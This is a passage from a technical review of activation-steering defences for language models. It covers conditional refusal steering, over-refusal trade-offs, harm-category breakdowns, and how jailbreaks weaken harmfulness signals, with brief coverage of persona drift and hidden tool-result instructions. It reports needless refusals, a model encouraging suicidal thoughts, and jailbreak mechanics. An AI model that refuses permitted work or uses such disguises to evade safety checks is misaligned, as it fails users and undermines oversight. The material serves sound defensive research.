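A separate classifier can trigger steering instead of the model's own activations. O'Brien and colleagues clamped Phi-3's refusal feature at 12 only when WildGuard, a finetuned classifier with 7 billion parameters, labelled the prompt unsafe.

| Condition | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | MMLU | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
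| Constant steering | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Steering when the classifier fires | 85.9% | 9.1% | 66.2% | 84.7% |

Nearly all of the damage disappeared, but so did about a quarter of the gain in refusals, because the classifier missed some harmful prompts. Refusals of XSTest's harmless requests rose only from 21.6% to 22.0%. The WildGuard figures may somewhat overstate how well the method works, since the same classifier decided both when to steer and whether an answer was a refusal, and its developers trained it on similar data.

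It is less clear what steering adds once such a classifier is in place, because Rao and colleagues' classifier stopped nearly all otherwise successful attacks on one model without any steering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a more useful role for steering, which is to handle borderline prompts that leave the classifier uncertain. Moderate steering might make the model more cautious on these prompts without forcing it to refuse, but they did not test this.

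### AlphaSteer: a push that vanishes on harmless requests

A threshold makes the push all or nothing. AlphaSteer, the method of Sheng and colleagues, instead calculates the push from the activation itself:

h' = h + λΔh

where Δ is a matrix and λ sets the strength. The aim is to find a matrix for which Δh is close to zero on harmless requests and close to the refusal direction r on harmful ones.

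The first condition uses the null space of the harmless activations, which is the set of directions in which none of them has a component. Suppose the harmless activations in a sample are (1, 0) and (3, 0). The second entry is zero in both, so the null space is the direction (0, 1). If Δ acts only on the second entry, it returns zero for both activations.

The second condition determines what Δ does with that entry. If a typical harmful request has the activation (2, 1) and the refusal direction is r = (0, 3), the matrix can map any activation (x, y) to y × (0, 3). With λ = 1, the harmful activation moves to (2, 4), while (1, 0) and (3, 0) stay where they are. A disguised request at (2, 0.5) is steered half as far, to (2, 2). Steering weakens gradually with the signs of harm instead of switching off at a threshold. However, the weaker steering may not be enough to cause a refusal.

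For real activations, the method collects the harmless examples as the columns of a matrix H_b and finds the null space from H_bH_bᵀ. This product has the same null space as H_b but stays the same size however many examples there are. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the null space, the projection is

P = UUᵀ

and the full matrix is Δ = MP. Since P removes everything that the harmless examples contain, Δ returns zero for them whatever M is. The method can then choose M entirely for its effect on harmful examples, by minimising

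‖MPH_m − R‖ + α‖MP‖

where the columns of H_m are harmful activations and every column of R is a copy of r. The second term discourages large entries, which reduces overfitting. A formula gives the answer directly, so the method needs no gradient descent.

Sheng and colleagues report that AlphaSteer made models refuse more reliably than earlier steering methods did across a range of jailbreaks, and that it largely preserved the models' general ability, which the earlier methods reduced. In their plots, AlphaSteer barely moved the activations from harmless prompts, whereas Surgical, which refines the refusal direction but applies it to every prompt, visibly shifted them.

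They describe their method as better grounded in theory than CAST, whose threshold comes from trial and error, but the theory guarantees a zero push only for activations made up of directions present in the harmless sample. A harmless request about an unusual subject could have a component in the supposed null space and be pushed towards refusal. With many varied examples, there may also be no direction in which all of them are exactly zero, so in practice the push on harmless requests is small but not zero. A jailbreak whose activation looks just like that of a harmless request would receive almost no push.

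### Detecting harm and switching to refusal

SafeSwitch relies more on trained parts. A small trained network called a probe reads the activations and predicts whether the model is about to give a harmful answer. If so, the model replaces its usual output matrix with a second one trained to favour refusals. The rest of the model keeps its original weights. SafeSwitch lies between steering and finetuning because it changes weights instead of activations, but only when the probe predicts harm.

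A detector can also work where steering fails. In a small model tested in July 2026, no steering setting restored refusals of harmful requests without also causing many refusals of harmless ones, but a detector that read the same representation without changing it worked.

### Why the share of harmful requests matters

A small over-refusal rate can affect many people because most requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful. Cutting ASR from 80% to 29%, as Guide Labs reports for Steerling-8B, would prevent harmful answers to 51 of the 100 harmful requests. If the same steering made the model refuse a hypothetical 5% of the 9,900 harmless requests, it would refuse 495 of them, almost ten for every harmful answer prevented.

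| Share of harmful requests | Harmful answers prevented | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 500 |
| 1% | 51 | 495 |
| 10% | 510 | 450 |

At a 1% share, the two numbers would be equal if the model refused about 0.5% of harmless requests. That does not make 0.5% the right target, because the harms are different. A person who gets a needless refusal can often rephrase or look elsewhere, while one usable set of instructions for a chemical weapon could do more harm than thousands of refusals. For milder harms, such as rude jokes, the needless refusals could easily be worse.

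The same arithmetic applies to detectors. By the estimate above, CAST flagged 81% of harmful requests to Hermes 2 Pro and 1.5% of harmless ones. Among the 10,000 requests, it would flag 81 harmful ones and about 150 harmless ones, so nearly two thirds of the requests it steered would be harmless. Lee and colleagues chose their threshold using equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, which gives false alarms far less weight than they have in ordinary traffic. An operator who expects few harmful requests should set a stricter threshold and accept that CAST will miss more of them.

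Over-refusal rates from XSTest can't be used directly in this calculation, because few real requests resemble its prompts. Suppose 2% of the harmless requests do, or 198 of the 9,900. The 17.4-point rise in over-refusal that CAST caused in Llama would add about 34 refusals among them, plus any among the other 9,702 requests. These refusals would probably mostly affect people whose work involves dangerous subjects, such as nurses asking about overdoses or security staff asking about malware. An average over all users can understate how poorly the model serves these people.

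### What is left of "no training"?

None of the steering methods here changes the model's original weights, but all of them need examples. CAST used 8,100 prompts labelled harmful or harmless, and built its refusal vector by combining 100 instructions with 100 refusing and 100 complying response openings. AlphaSteer needs both harmful and harmless prompts, plus a refusal direction. O'Brien and colleagues spent about a week training an SAE for Phi-3 on two billion tokens, and the conditional version of their method used a classifier that another team had finetuned.

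These methods mainly save developers from writing refusals and running gradient descent on the whole model. Lee and colleagues say that most of their experiments take less than an hour to repeat, and an operator can later adjust a threshold without refitting anything. As with finetuning, developers still have to decide which requests count as harmful and supply labeled examples. The same borderline requests are also difficult for both approaches. For example, a detector fitted only on bomb-making and everyday questions has no training examples near the boundary between a chemistry lesson and a weapon recipe.

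Extra examples may also help a detector less than they help finetuning. CAST's performance levelled off quickly as Lee and colleagues added data. They attribute this to CAST's reliance on distinctions the model already represents. If a model represents two kinds of request in nearly the same way at the layer that CAST reads, a better condition vector cannot separate them. Finetuning can change the representation, as HARC does.

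Developers may also have to refit the detector after any later finetuning of the model, because finetuning can shift the model's activations enough to make the old vectors unreliable.

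## How do attack success rates differ across kinds of harm?

When a study reports only one attack success rate (ASR), readers can miss a kind of harm that steering barely affects. Few steering studies publish a rate for each kind. In one that does, the share of unsafe answers from an older Llama model after steering differed by up to 35 percentage points between kinds of harm on the study's larger set of questions. For a newer Llama model, the difference was only a few points.

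### How benchmarks sort harm

Each benchmark has its own list of harms and its own definition of a successful attack.

| Benchmark | Categories | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 45, from personal insults to unqualified medical advice | The model carries out the request |
| HarmBench | 7, including chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and copyright | A classifier finds the requested behaviour in the answer |
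| StrongREJECT | 6, including violence, disinformation and illegal goods | A graded score for how specific and convincing the answer is |
| WildGuard | 13, including private information, fraud and mental health crises | A classifier or human annotator labels the answer harmful |

StrongREJECT gives each answer that isn't a refusal two ratings from 1 to 5, one for specificity and one for convincingness, then converts them to a single score between 0 and 1. An answer rated 3 for both gets a score of 0.5, while a judge that only labels answers harmful or harmless might count it as a full success.

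Benchmarks and developers also differ on which requests a model should refuse. SORRY-Bench counts unqualified legal and medical advice as harmful, though many developers allow their models to give it. In a test by Lee and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused 76.2% of the SORRY-Bench prompts. Meta may never have trained the model to refuse some of the prompts it answered.

The choice of prompts can change which method looks better, even with the same model and judge. Garg and colleagues compared TRACE with conditional activation steering (CAST) and a safety reminder in the prompt. The table gives the ASR for Llama-3.1-8B, judged by the HarmBench classifier.

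| Method | WildGuard prompts | S-Eval prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 85.4% | 76.6% |
| Safety reminder | 59.2% | 45.0% |
| CAST | 70.9% | 21.9% |
| TRACE | 59.2% | 11.0% |

The reminder did better than CAST on WildGuard but much worse on S-Eval. Because the ranking changed with the benchmark, and studies often use different judges too, rates from different studies can't be pooled.

### Averaging by prompt or by category

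Suppose a benchmark has 90 prompts about fraud, with an ASR of 10%, and 10 about weapons, with an ASR of 80%. The model gives 9 harmful answers about fraud and 8 about weapons, so the average by prompt is 17%. The average by category is (10% + 80%) / 2, or 45%. The choice can also reverse a ranking:

| Method | Fraud, 90 prompts | Weapons, 10 prompts | Average by prompt | Average by category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
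| A | 10% | 80% | 17% | 45% |
| B | 20% | 30% | 21% | 25% |

Averaging by category stops the largest category from dominating, but it gives small samples a lot of weight. One more harmful answer about weapons would raise the average by category by 5 points and the average by prompt by only 1 point. Neither average accounts for how often people make each kind of request or how much damage an answer could do. Publishing the rate and the number of prompts for each category would let readers apply their own weights.

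When every category has the same number of prompts, the average over prompts equals the average over categories, but it can still hide categories where the model rarely refuses. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts in each of its 45 categories. With CAST, Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of the 450 prompts, all but 75. Those 75 could be spread evenly across the categories, or they could include every prompt in seven categories and half of those in an eighth.

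The same uncertainty applies to Steerling-8B, for which Guide Labs published only the overall fall in attack success rate, from 80% to 29%. If the four categories it named were the only ones and were equal in size, final rates of 10%, 10%, 16% and 80% would fit that result. The method might then have had no effect on one category, such as manipulation.

Most of the other steering results also combine different harms. TRACE's main results are broken down by model and dataset, AlphaSteer's by jailbreak, and REINS's headline result is a single rate for 300 requests. Belo and colleagues break down their results for CALM only by dataset, and leave finer categories of harm to later work. Their closest comparison between kinds of harm uses 500 harmful instructions and 500 provocations, such as threats and discriminatory statements. In a version of Llama 3 without its refusal direction, suppressing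 20 concepts raised the number of harmless answers from 26 to 103 on the instructions and from 109 to 149 on the provocations. Both sets mix several subjects, so the difference may reflect the form of the request more than the kind of harm.

PaCE is an exception, and its scores on the smaller LLaMA2 model showed that the best method can depend on the category.

### A separate vector for each category

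Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to steer each kind of harm separately. For each category, they computed the difference between the mean attention activations on harmless and harmful texts, then added it at every token position in one layer.

They took harmful questions from CatQA, a dataset with 50 questions in each of 11 categories, and used three of the categories. They tried three ways of making the vector:

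- **Matched:** GPT-4 wrote a harmless question on the same topic as each harmful one.
- **Everyday:** the harmless texts were ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, on any topic.
- **Sorted by answer:** GPT-4 judged the model's answers, and the researchers grouped the activations by whether the answer was safe. A harmful question that the model had refused therefore counted as safe.

The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 judged unsafe, which is the ASR for these direct questions.

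| Model | Category | No steering | Matched | Everyday | Sorted by answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Adult content | 70% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| | Hate, harassment, violence | 80% | 65% | 0% | 50% |
| | Physical harm | 80% | 55% | 0% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | Adult content | 87.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Hate, harassment, violence | 92.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Physical harm | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

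Adult content was the hardest or joint hardest category to suppress in Llama 2, depending on the unit of comparison. In Llama 3, every attack success rate fell to zero, so the categories did not differ. But with matched questions, the coherence of Llama 3's answers, as scored by a separate model, fell by about a third or more in each category. Some of the apparent safety may therefore come from incoherent answers.

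The rates are also imprecise. All are multiples of 2.5 points, which would fit a test of 40 questions per category. With 40 questions, the 95% interval for a rate of 80% is about 65% to 90%, and a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 9%. Each category has only 50 questions, so a test on 40 would leave at most 10 for making the vector unless the researchers used some questions for both. They also tried several layers and reported the best result for each category, which probably makes steering look somewhat more effective than it would be on new questions.

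A second experiment used BeaverTails, a much larger dataset of requests and answers. The researchers made each vector from 1,500 examples per category and tested it on 150 to 200 others. Here the harmless texts came from a general "safe" category, so their topics did not match those of the harmful ones. Coherence scores usually range from 0 to 4, and each coherence column shows the score before and after steering.

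| Model and category | Unsafe, no steering | Unsafe, general vector | Coherence | Unsafe, sorted by answer | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, child abuse | 80.3% | 58.0% | 2.27 → 2.08 | 68.0% | 2.18 → 2.20 |
| Llama 2, terrorism and organised crime | 82.7% | 48.0% | 2.29 → 2.06 | 64.0% | 2.29 → 2.04 |
| Llama 2, hate speech | 56.7% | 32.0% | 2.28 → 2.14 | 32.7% | 2.16 → 2.12 |
| Llama 3, child abuse | 80.1% | 0.7% | 2.44 → 1.95 | 5.3% | 2.40 → 2.38 |
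| Llama 3, terrorism and organised crime | 85.3% | 3.3% | 2.53 → 1.99 | 7.3% | 2.49 → 2.66 |
| Llama 3, hate speech | 61.3% | 2.9% | 2.34 → 2.01 | 3.3% | 2.29 → 2.39 |

In Llama 2, hate speech ended with the lowest attack success rate partly because it started with the lowest. Steering with the general vector removed 44% of the unsafe answers about hate speech and 42% of those about terrorism, but only 28% of those about child abuse, the hardest of the three to suppress. The final rate for child abuse was 10 percentage points higher than for terrorism, though each category had about 150 questions, so chance could explain that gap.

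The study's strongest results came from using vectors sorted by answer on Llama 3. This removed more than 90% of the unsafe answers in all three categories and left coherence about the same or slightly higher. It is unclear why the older model responded so much less. The tables don't include a finetuned version of either model, so they don't show whether finetuning would also be less effective in the same categories.

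### SafeSteer: staying on the topic without refusing

Three of the same four researchers developed the method further in *SAFESTEER* (Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues, 2025), which aims to produce safe answers on the same topic instead of refusals. One of its examples is a crime-themed video game, where a character has to talk about crime without helping a player commit one, and a general refusal vector would spoil the game by making the character refuse to discuss it.

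The unsafe rates they report for CatQA repeat those from 2024 and so aren't independent evidence. But sample answers from Llama 2 help explain why the unsafe rate fell from 80% to zero in two categories, hate and physical harm. Four of the samples came from steering with vectors made from everyday instructions. Three of these, all answers to questions about hate or physical harm, were meaningless strings of words such as "the" and "and". The fourth, about adult content, was readable, and the unsafe rate in that category fell only to 60%.

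Four samples are too few to be sure, but Llama 2's attack success rates of zero are probably largely due to gibberish in its responses. The scoring model's helpfulness ratings didn't reflect this problem, since their average rose after steering in both categories where gibberish appeared.

Ghosh and colleagues made three changes to improve the text. They took the vectors from Llama 2's chat version and used them to steer the other version. They chose safe examples whose answers contained some form of refusal, which they found kept the steered answers closer to the topic. They also discarded the smaller half of the differences between harmful and harmless activations. If four differences had lengths of 1, 2, 5 and 6, only the differences of 5 and 6 would count towards the vector. A small difference may mean the model hardly distinguishes the harmful text from the harmless text.

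They then compared how helpful the chat version's steered answers were on 150 questions per category. SEA is an earlier steering method that projects activations towards those of good examples, and CAA stands for contrastive activation addition.

| Category | No steering | SafeSteer | SEA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse | 3.10 | 3.16 | 2.71 | 1.91 |
| Hate speech | 3.29 | 3.46 | 2.77 | 1.96 |
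| Terrorism and organised crime | 3.30 | 3.03 | 2.76 | 1.88 |

SafeSteer kept answers more helpful than the other two methods did in every category, though its answers about terrorism were somewhat less helpful than those without steering. This comparison measures only helpfulness. Because the chat model was already fairly safe, the results provide little evidence of how many harmful answers SafeSteer would prevent.

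An answer can also be safe and on topic without being good. When someone asked how to fabricate a news story about a religious group, the steered Llama 2 gave a short history of fake news instead. The answer claimed that the British government forged a letter from Queen Victoria in 1835 to discredit the Chartists, but she didn't become queen until 1837. Another person asked whether it would be funny to swap their mother's blood pressure medication for candy. The steered model's answer was that the plan probably wouldn't work because she might notice, with no mention of the danger to her health. A judge checking only for harmful instructions could pass both answers.

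Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't reliable enough to be a product's only safety filter.

### CAST: refusing only chosen kinds of request

CAST instead uses the same refusal vector for every category, with a separate test for each category to decide when to apply it. Lee and colleagues built tests for sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice. They started with 1,300 ordinary instructions and had GPT-4o rewrite each one for all five categories. One set included requests for three adjectives describing a day, three aspects of copyright law and three actions for a heist. The versions in each set began with the same word and had similar lengths, so the tests could not easily rely on those features.

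Each category had 700 prompts as positive examples and, as negative examples, the 3,500 from the other categories and the original instructions. The best layer for the test varied by category. In both Hermes 2 Pro and Llama 3.1 Instruct, it was layer 3 for crime planning, layer 4 for legal opinions and layer 7 for hate speech. For every category, the refusal vector acted much later, mostly between layers 17 and 24.

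Lee and colleagues report that adding a refusal vector when a request matched a chosen category made Hermes 2 Pro refuse that category while it still answered most others. They could also combine tests so that the model refused requests that involved either hate speech or a legal opinion. Subtracting the vector instead made a model answer a category that it normally refused. Combining rules that added refusals with rules that removed them worked less well, because the two could conflict.

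The refusal rates for each category appear only in charts, and the way refusals were counted may distort comparisons between categories. An answer counted as a refusal if a classifier labelled it as one, or if it contained any of a list of words that included "illegal", "harm" and "consequences". A helpful answer about copyright law could easily contain one of these. If the search also matched parts of words, any health answer that mentioned a pharmacist would count as a refusal, because "pharmacist" contains "harm".

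CAST can also reverse a test so that the model refuses everything outside one category, which could be used to keep a health assistant to health questions. Lee and colleagues found that this also worked on four kinds of request they had not used to build the tests: gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware. It worked better when the allowed category was very different from the others. For instance, restricting a model to hate speech blocked other subjects more effectively than restricting it to legal opinions did, probably because legal questions overlap with questions about crime, money and privacy.

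### Does a vector for one kind of harm work on another?

One vector is probably enough to produce refusals. CAST used the same vector in all five categories, and the 11 refusal directions that Joad and colleagues found had similar effects on how often a model refused. CAST's use of separate tests and layers for different categories suggests that deciding when to refuse is more category-specific.

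It is less clear whether a vector that steers answers away from one kind of harm would also work on another. Neither Bhattacharjee and colleagues nor Ghosh and colleagues report using one category's vector on another category's questions, so the rest of this argument is inference.

Suppose an activation has three entries, for hate as a topic, weapons as a topic, and harmfulness. A harmful question about hate is (1, 0, 1), a harmless one on the same topic is (1, 0, 0), and an everyday question is (0, 0, 0). Subtracting the harmful activation from each of the harmless ones gives two possible vectors:

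- With the matched question, the vector is (0, 0, −1), which reduces only harmfulness.
- With the everyday question, the vector is (−1, 0, −1), which also pushes away from hate as a topic.

Adding these vectors to a harmful question about weapons, (0, 1, 1), gives (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). Both vectors remove the harm, but the one from the everyday question also subtracts a topic that the request never contained. A vector made from matched questions should therefore transfer more cleanly and keep answers on topic better. A vector made from everyday questions suppresses both the topic and the harm, which could explain why it lowered some unsafe rates further.

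This assumes that the model represents harmfulness in the same way for hate and weapons. If it represented them separately, a vector for one would have no effect on the other. Researchers can find a general harmfulness direction from mixed prompts, which suggests that the representations partly overlap but doesn't show by how much. Applying each category's vector to the questions in every category would test this directly, and with three categories would take only nine combinations.

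Some requests, such as those about self-harm, would still need something other than a plain refusal even if a single vector could remove every kind of harm. Among the harmless directions that CALM found in Gemma 2 9B, Belo and colleagues labelled one as strong moral refusal and another as empathetic support with crisis help.

### Harm that depends on intent

Requests about weapons usually contain words and ideas that most other text lacks, which gives concept suppression something to remove. Manipulative messages have less distinctive content. "Grandma, I need you to send money today" could come from a grandson in trouble or from a fraudster. Suppressing the concepts of family or banking wouldn't address what is wrong with the fraudster's version. Suppressing persuasion might, but it would also affect advertisements, charity appeals and advice to stop smoking.

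This is likely to be a problem for Steerling-8B because nearly all its named concepts are subjects. No published test directly compares the two kinds of harm, so the size of the problem is unknown.

In one of SafeSteer's failures, the steered model was asked for insults aimed at someone from Algeria. Its answer no longer mentioned Algeria but kept much of the hostility, listing remarks such as calling the person a liar. In another failure, the steered model answered a request for jokes about Mexicans with several stereotypes, where the unsteered model had given one. Ghosh and colleagues say that SafeSteer's failures are generally less harmful than the original answers, but the second example doesn't support that.

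Harmless requests can also share a subject with harmful ones. One of CAST's examples of crime planning asks for a plan to enter a secure building discreetly, which either a burglar or a company testing its own security might want. A test built from such examples will probably block both. Researchers could measure this by writing pairs of requests that share a subject and differ only in purpose, then reporting ASR on the harmful half and over-refusal on the harmless half for each category. If a request gives no sign of its purpose, neither steering nor finetuning can tell the two people apart.

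## Does steering still work when a harmful request is disguised?

Steering can stop many disguised requests, including kinds that researchers didn't use to build the steering vector. But strong protection often makes the model less useful, and most tests used attackers who knew nothing about the steering. Steering towards other goals, such as tidier formatting or fewer needless refusals, can make jailbreaks more successful.

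### How a disguise weakens the signal of harm

Some methods steer only when the activations show signs of harm. Suppose a method steers when an activation's harmfulness component is above 2, and a direct request for a weapon has a component of 3. If disguising the request lowers the component to 1, the method doesn't steer, even though the person wants the same information. AlphaSteer would still steer, but more weakly.

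Real jailbreaks often make the activations for a harmful request more like those for a harmless one. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé plotted activations from Qwen-2.5-7B along the two directions in which they varied most. Harmful requests inside jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than undisguised harmful requests did.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) measured how jailbreaks change a model's activations along a harmfulness direction. They found this direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless versions that kept most of the same words. In most of the seven chat models, successful jailbreaks clearly reduced the harmfulness signal at the end of the prompt.

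The jailbreaks that most reduced the signal of harm were not the most successful ones, so a weaker signal only partly explains why jailbreaks work. Chua and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal instead.

### Reversing the change a jailbreak causes

If a jailbreak shifts the activations in a consistent way, steering can shift them back. Ball and colleagues built a vector for each type of jailbreak from 282 pairs of prompts:

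v = (1/N) Σ [h(request with jailbreak) − h(request alone)]

They took both activations at the last token of the prompt, then subtracted v at every token when the model received a jailbreak.

Suppose the first entry of an activation measures harmfulness. A plain request has the activation (3, 1), and a jailbreak changes it to (1, 2), so the change v is (−2, 1). Subtracting v restores (3, 1). If a different type of jailbreak changes the same request's activation to (1.5, 1.5), subtracting v gives (3.5, 0.5). The harmfulness entry is high again, even though v came from the first jailbreak.

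The real vectors pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.49 to 0.66 depending on the model. To test whether they transferred, the researchers collected 20 successful jailbreaks of each type, so the attack success rate (ASR) started at 100%. The table shows the average ASR after steering. For the third column, they first removed the harmfulness direction from each vector.

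| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Same vectors without harmfulness | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

A random vector of the same length stopped 29% to 43% of the jailbreaks, occasionally by making the model answer a different question. The jailbreak vectors stopped nearly all of them, mostly with direct refusals. In three of the models, the vectors seem to work largely by restoring the signal of harm. In MPT, they worked almost as well without restoring it.

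Qwen had the best result but also the largest drop in MMLU score, 16 percentage points compared with at most 5 in the other models. Ball and colleagues used one fixed steering strength and left tuning to later work, so weaker steering might have kept more of Qwen's ability. They also chose the jailbreaks in advance, so no attacker could adapt to the steering.

### Choosing the features that jailbreaks change

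*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its method, CC-Delta, averages each feature's activation over the tokens of a harmful request on its own, then over the same tokens inside a jailbreak. If the first average is higher, the jailbreak weakened the feature.

The method discards features that changed in more than 95% of the pairs, because these probably reflect the jailbreaks' format. It then keeps features that a statistical test finds to have shifted consistently in one direction, and ranks them by

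R = |median(x)| / (sd(x) + ε)

where sd is the standard deviation and ε is a small constant. A feature with a median change of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5 scores about 2. One with a median change of 5 but a standard deviation of 10 scores only 0.5, because its changes are less reliable.

Steering adds back the average change Δᵢ in each selected feature:

h' = h + α Σ Δᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the feature's direction and α is the strength. The added vector is the same for every request, so there is no test for harm that a disguise could evade. The SAE is also unnecessary once the vector exists. Running it at every token took 13 to 29 times as long as adding the finished vector.

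In Llama-3.1-8B, the jailbreaks weakened all 25 of the highest-ranked features, and 19 of them were never active inside a jailbreak. This agrees with Ball and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks suppress something the model would otherwise represent. But some of the top features had automatic labels about musicians and health-conscious drinks, so an operator who searched the labels for harmful concepts would have missed them.

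#### Safety against usefulness

Assogba and colleagues used 808 harmful requests to study four chat models, half to build the vectors and half for testing. They applied twelve jailbreaks but built the vectors from only five. Six of the other seven reworded the request, so the method could not have compared matching words.

Their safety score is 100 minus the average StrongREJECT score, which gives partial credit for vague harmful answers, so it can't be converted directly into an ASR. Utility is the average of MMLU, IFEval (a test of instruction following), and the fluency of the model's answers. Each cell below gives safety, then utility. For each of the two steering methods, the researchers chose the safest setting at which none of the three utility measures fell by more than 10 points. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is the same kind of steering without an SAE. Latent adversarial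 training (LAT) is a form of finetuning that disturbs the model's activations during training so that it learns to stay safe despite the disturbance.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.9 / 74.2 | 56.2 / 84.4 | 67.5 / 84.2 | 53.3 / 84.7 |
| Safety reminder in prompt | 60.1 / 74.8 | 63.8 / 84.2 | 77.3 / 84.2 | 64.1 / 85.1 |
| CAA | 60.4 / 70.5 | 70.1 / 80.7 | 67.4 / 84.2 | 57.3 / 80.8 |
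| CC-Delta | 63.3 / 70.7 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 70.4 / 79.5 |
| LAT | 91.3 / 65.5 | 99.3 / 60.8 | 99.8 / 35.9 | 79.5 / 83.1 |

CC-Delta was much safer than CAA on Qwen, moderately safer on Llama, and about as safe on Gemma-2-9B. On Llama, a simple reminder did better than either method without making the model less useful. LAT beat CC-Delta on both measures for Qwen, but it cut Llama's instruction-following score from 84.5 to 17.4. LAT also used about twice as much training data.

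Without the 10-point limit, CC-Delta reached a safety score of about 99 on every model. Fluency then fell below 20%, and to zero on two models, so most of the high score came from unreadable answers.

The fluency measure may also be unfair to some finetuning methods. Assogba and colleagues measured fluency on answers to undisguised harmful requests, but Circuit Breakers, another of their baselines, trains the model to produce incoherent text in response to those requests. On Qwen, Circuit Breakers had a safety score of 86.2 and nearly preserved performance on MMLU and instruction following. Its fluency of 1.9% pulled its utility score down to 50.7, even though users don't need fluent answers to harmful requests.

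#### Jailbreaks left out of the fitting

CC-Delta balanced safety and utility better than CAA in all four models on the seven jailbreaks that were not used to build the vectors. CAA did better on Gemma-2-9B on jailbreaks that had been used, so SAE features may help mainly because they generalise better.

A harder test used PAIR, the attack in which a second model keeps rewording the request. The table gives safety scores. "Limit" is the largest drop allowed in any of the three utility measures, and the moderation row gives the scores when OpenAI's moderation service checks the model's answers.

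| Defence | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 19.4 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| CAA, 10-point limit | 24.4 | 21.8 | 18.3 | 21.1 |
| CC-Delta, 10-point limit | 29.6 | 25.2 | 32.0 | 36.4 |
| Moderation service | 41.8 | 43.1 | 35.6 | 41.3 |
| CAA, 25-point limit | 48.4 | 22.4 | 18.3 | 27.5 |
| CC-Delta, 25-point limit | 67.5 | 34.1 | 66.7 | 62.9 |

Steering that kept the model useful left it vulnerable to most of these attacks, as in O'Brien and colleagues' tests of PAIR. The moderation service was safer than CC-Delta on all four models at the 10-point limit, but CC-Delta was safer on three of them at the 25-point limit. The comparison doesn't count any harmless requests that the moderation service would have blocked.

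Assogba and colleagues call this attack adaptive, but they don't say whether the second model received answers from the steered model or the original one. Either way, PAIR uses only the answers and has no access to the steering vector.

### Pushing straight towards refusal

A simpler option is to push every answer towards refusal, whatever the disguise. Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) did this in *Always Refuse* with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using a vector built from about 3,900 safe and 3,900 unsafe prompts. They added the vector at one layer while the model wrote the first few tokens, and tested the method on WildJailbreak, which has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones written in the style of jailbreaks.

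| Condition | ASR | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 51.9% | 45.1% | 5.2% |
| Safety instruction | 47.3% | 49.9% | 6.7% |
| Refusal vector | 31.3% | 68.6% | 7.1% |

Steering worked better than the instruction and added only about four refusals among the 210 harmless prompts, but about three fifths of the previously successful attacks still succeeded. The failures typically involved technical knowledge with legitimate uses, such as chemical mixtures. In the one success shown, the steered model refused to write a novel about a president with a drug addiction, which many people would consider needless.

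As printed, the vector points from unsafe prompts to safe ones, the reverse of the direction that Arditi and colleagues added to make models refuse. The two-page paper doesn't explain the difference or give the steering strength. The test used a fixed set of prompts, so it didn't measure how well steering works against an attacker who knows about it.

### Keeping a model in its usual role

Some conversations become harmful without anyone disguising a request. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes three ways a chat model's persona can drift: a single jailbreak, slow escalation over a long conversation, and content that gradually pulls the model out of its usual role. In the third case, the user may not want anything harmful, so a test for harm in the first message would find nothing.

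The researchers averaged a model's activations while it answered as its normal assistant self, then subtracted the average for a range of other roles. The resulting direction is the assistant axis. Activation capping keeps each activation from falling too low along it:

h' = h + max(0, τ − h·v)v

where v is the axis, with length 1, and τ is the lowest level allowed. With v = (0, 1) and τ = 3, the activation (2, 1) becomes (2, 3), while (2, 5) stays the same. The method therefore changes little as long as the model behaves normally, and it needs no judgement about whether a request is harmful.

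The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one of the case studies. Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in emotional distress, drifted away from the assistant role over many turns, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. With capping, the model's answers were less harmful.

These cases illustrate the method well but are weak evidence that it is reliable. The researchers replayed each conversation with the same user messages, so the person or model playing the user could not try another approach when the first failed.

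### Instructions hidden in tool results

When a model acts as an agent, an attacker can also hide instructions in the emails, web pages and other content it reads through tools. The model should ignore those instructions and finish the task the user gave it, such as summarizing their email. It shouldn't refuse the task, because the user's request is legitimate.

In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) looked for a direction that makes a model treat text as an instruction to follow. He compared cases where models followed a hidden instruction with otherwise matching cases where they resisted it. He kept a direction only if subtracting it made the model follow fewer hidden instructions without making it stop acting. Where he could measure the reverse, he also required that adding the direction make the model follow more of them.

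CounterSteer subtracts the direction from every token of a tool result while the model reads it, then restores the activation's original length:

h' = ‖h‖ (h − sd) / ‖h − sd‖

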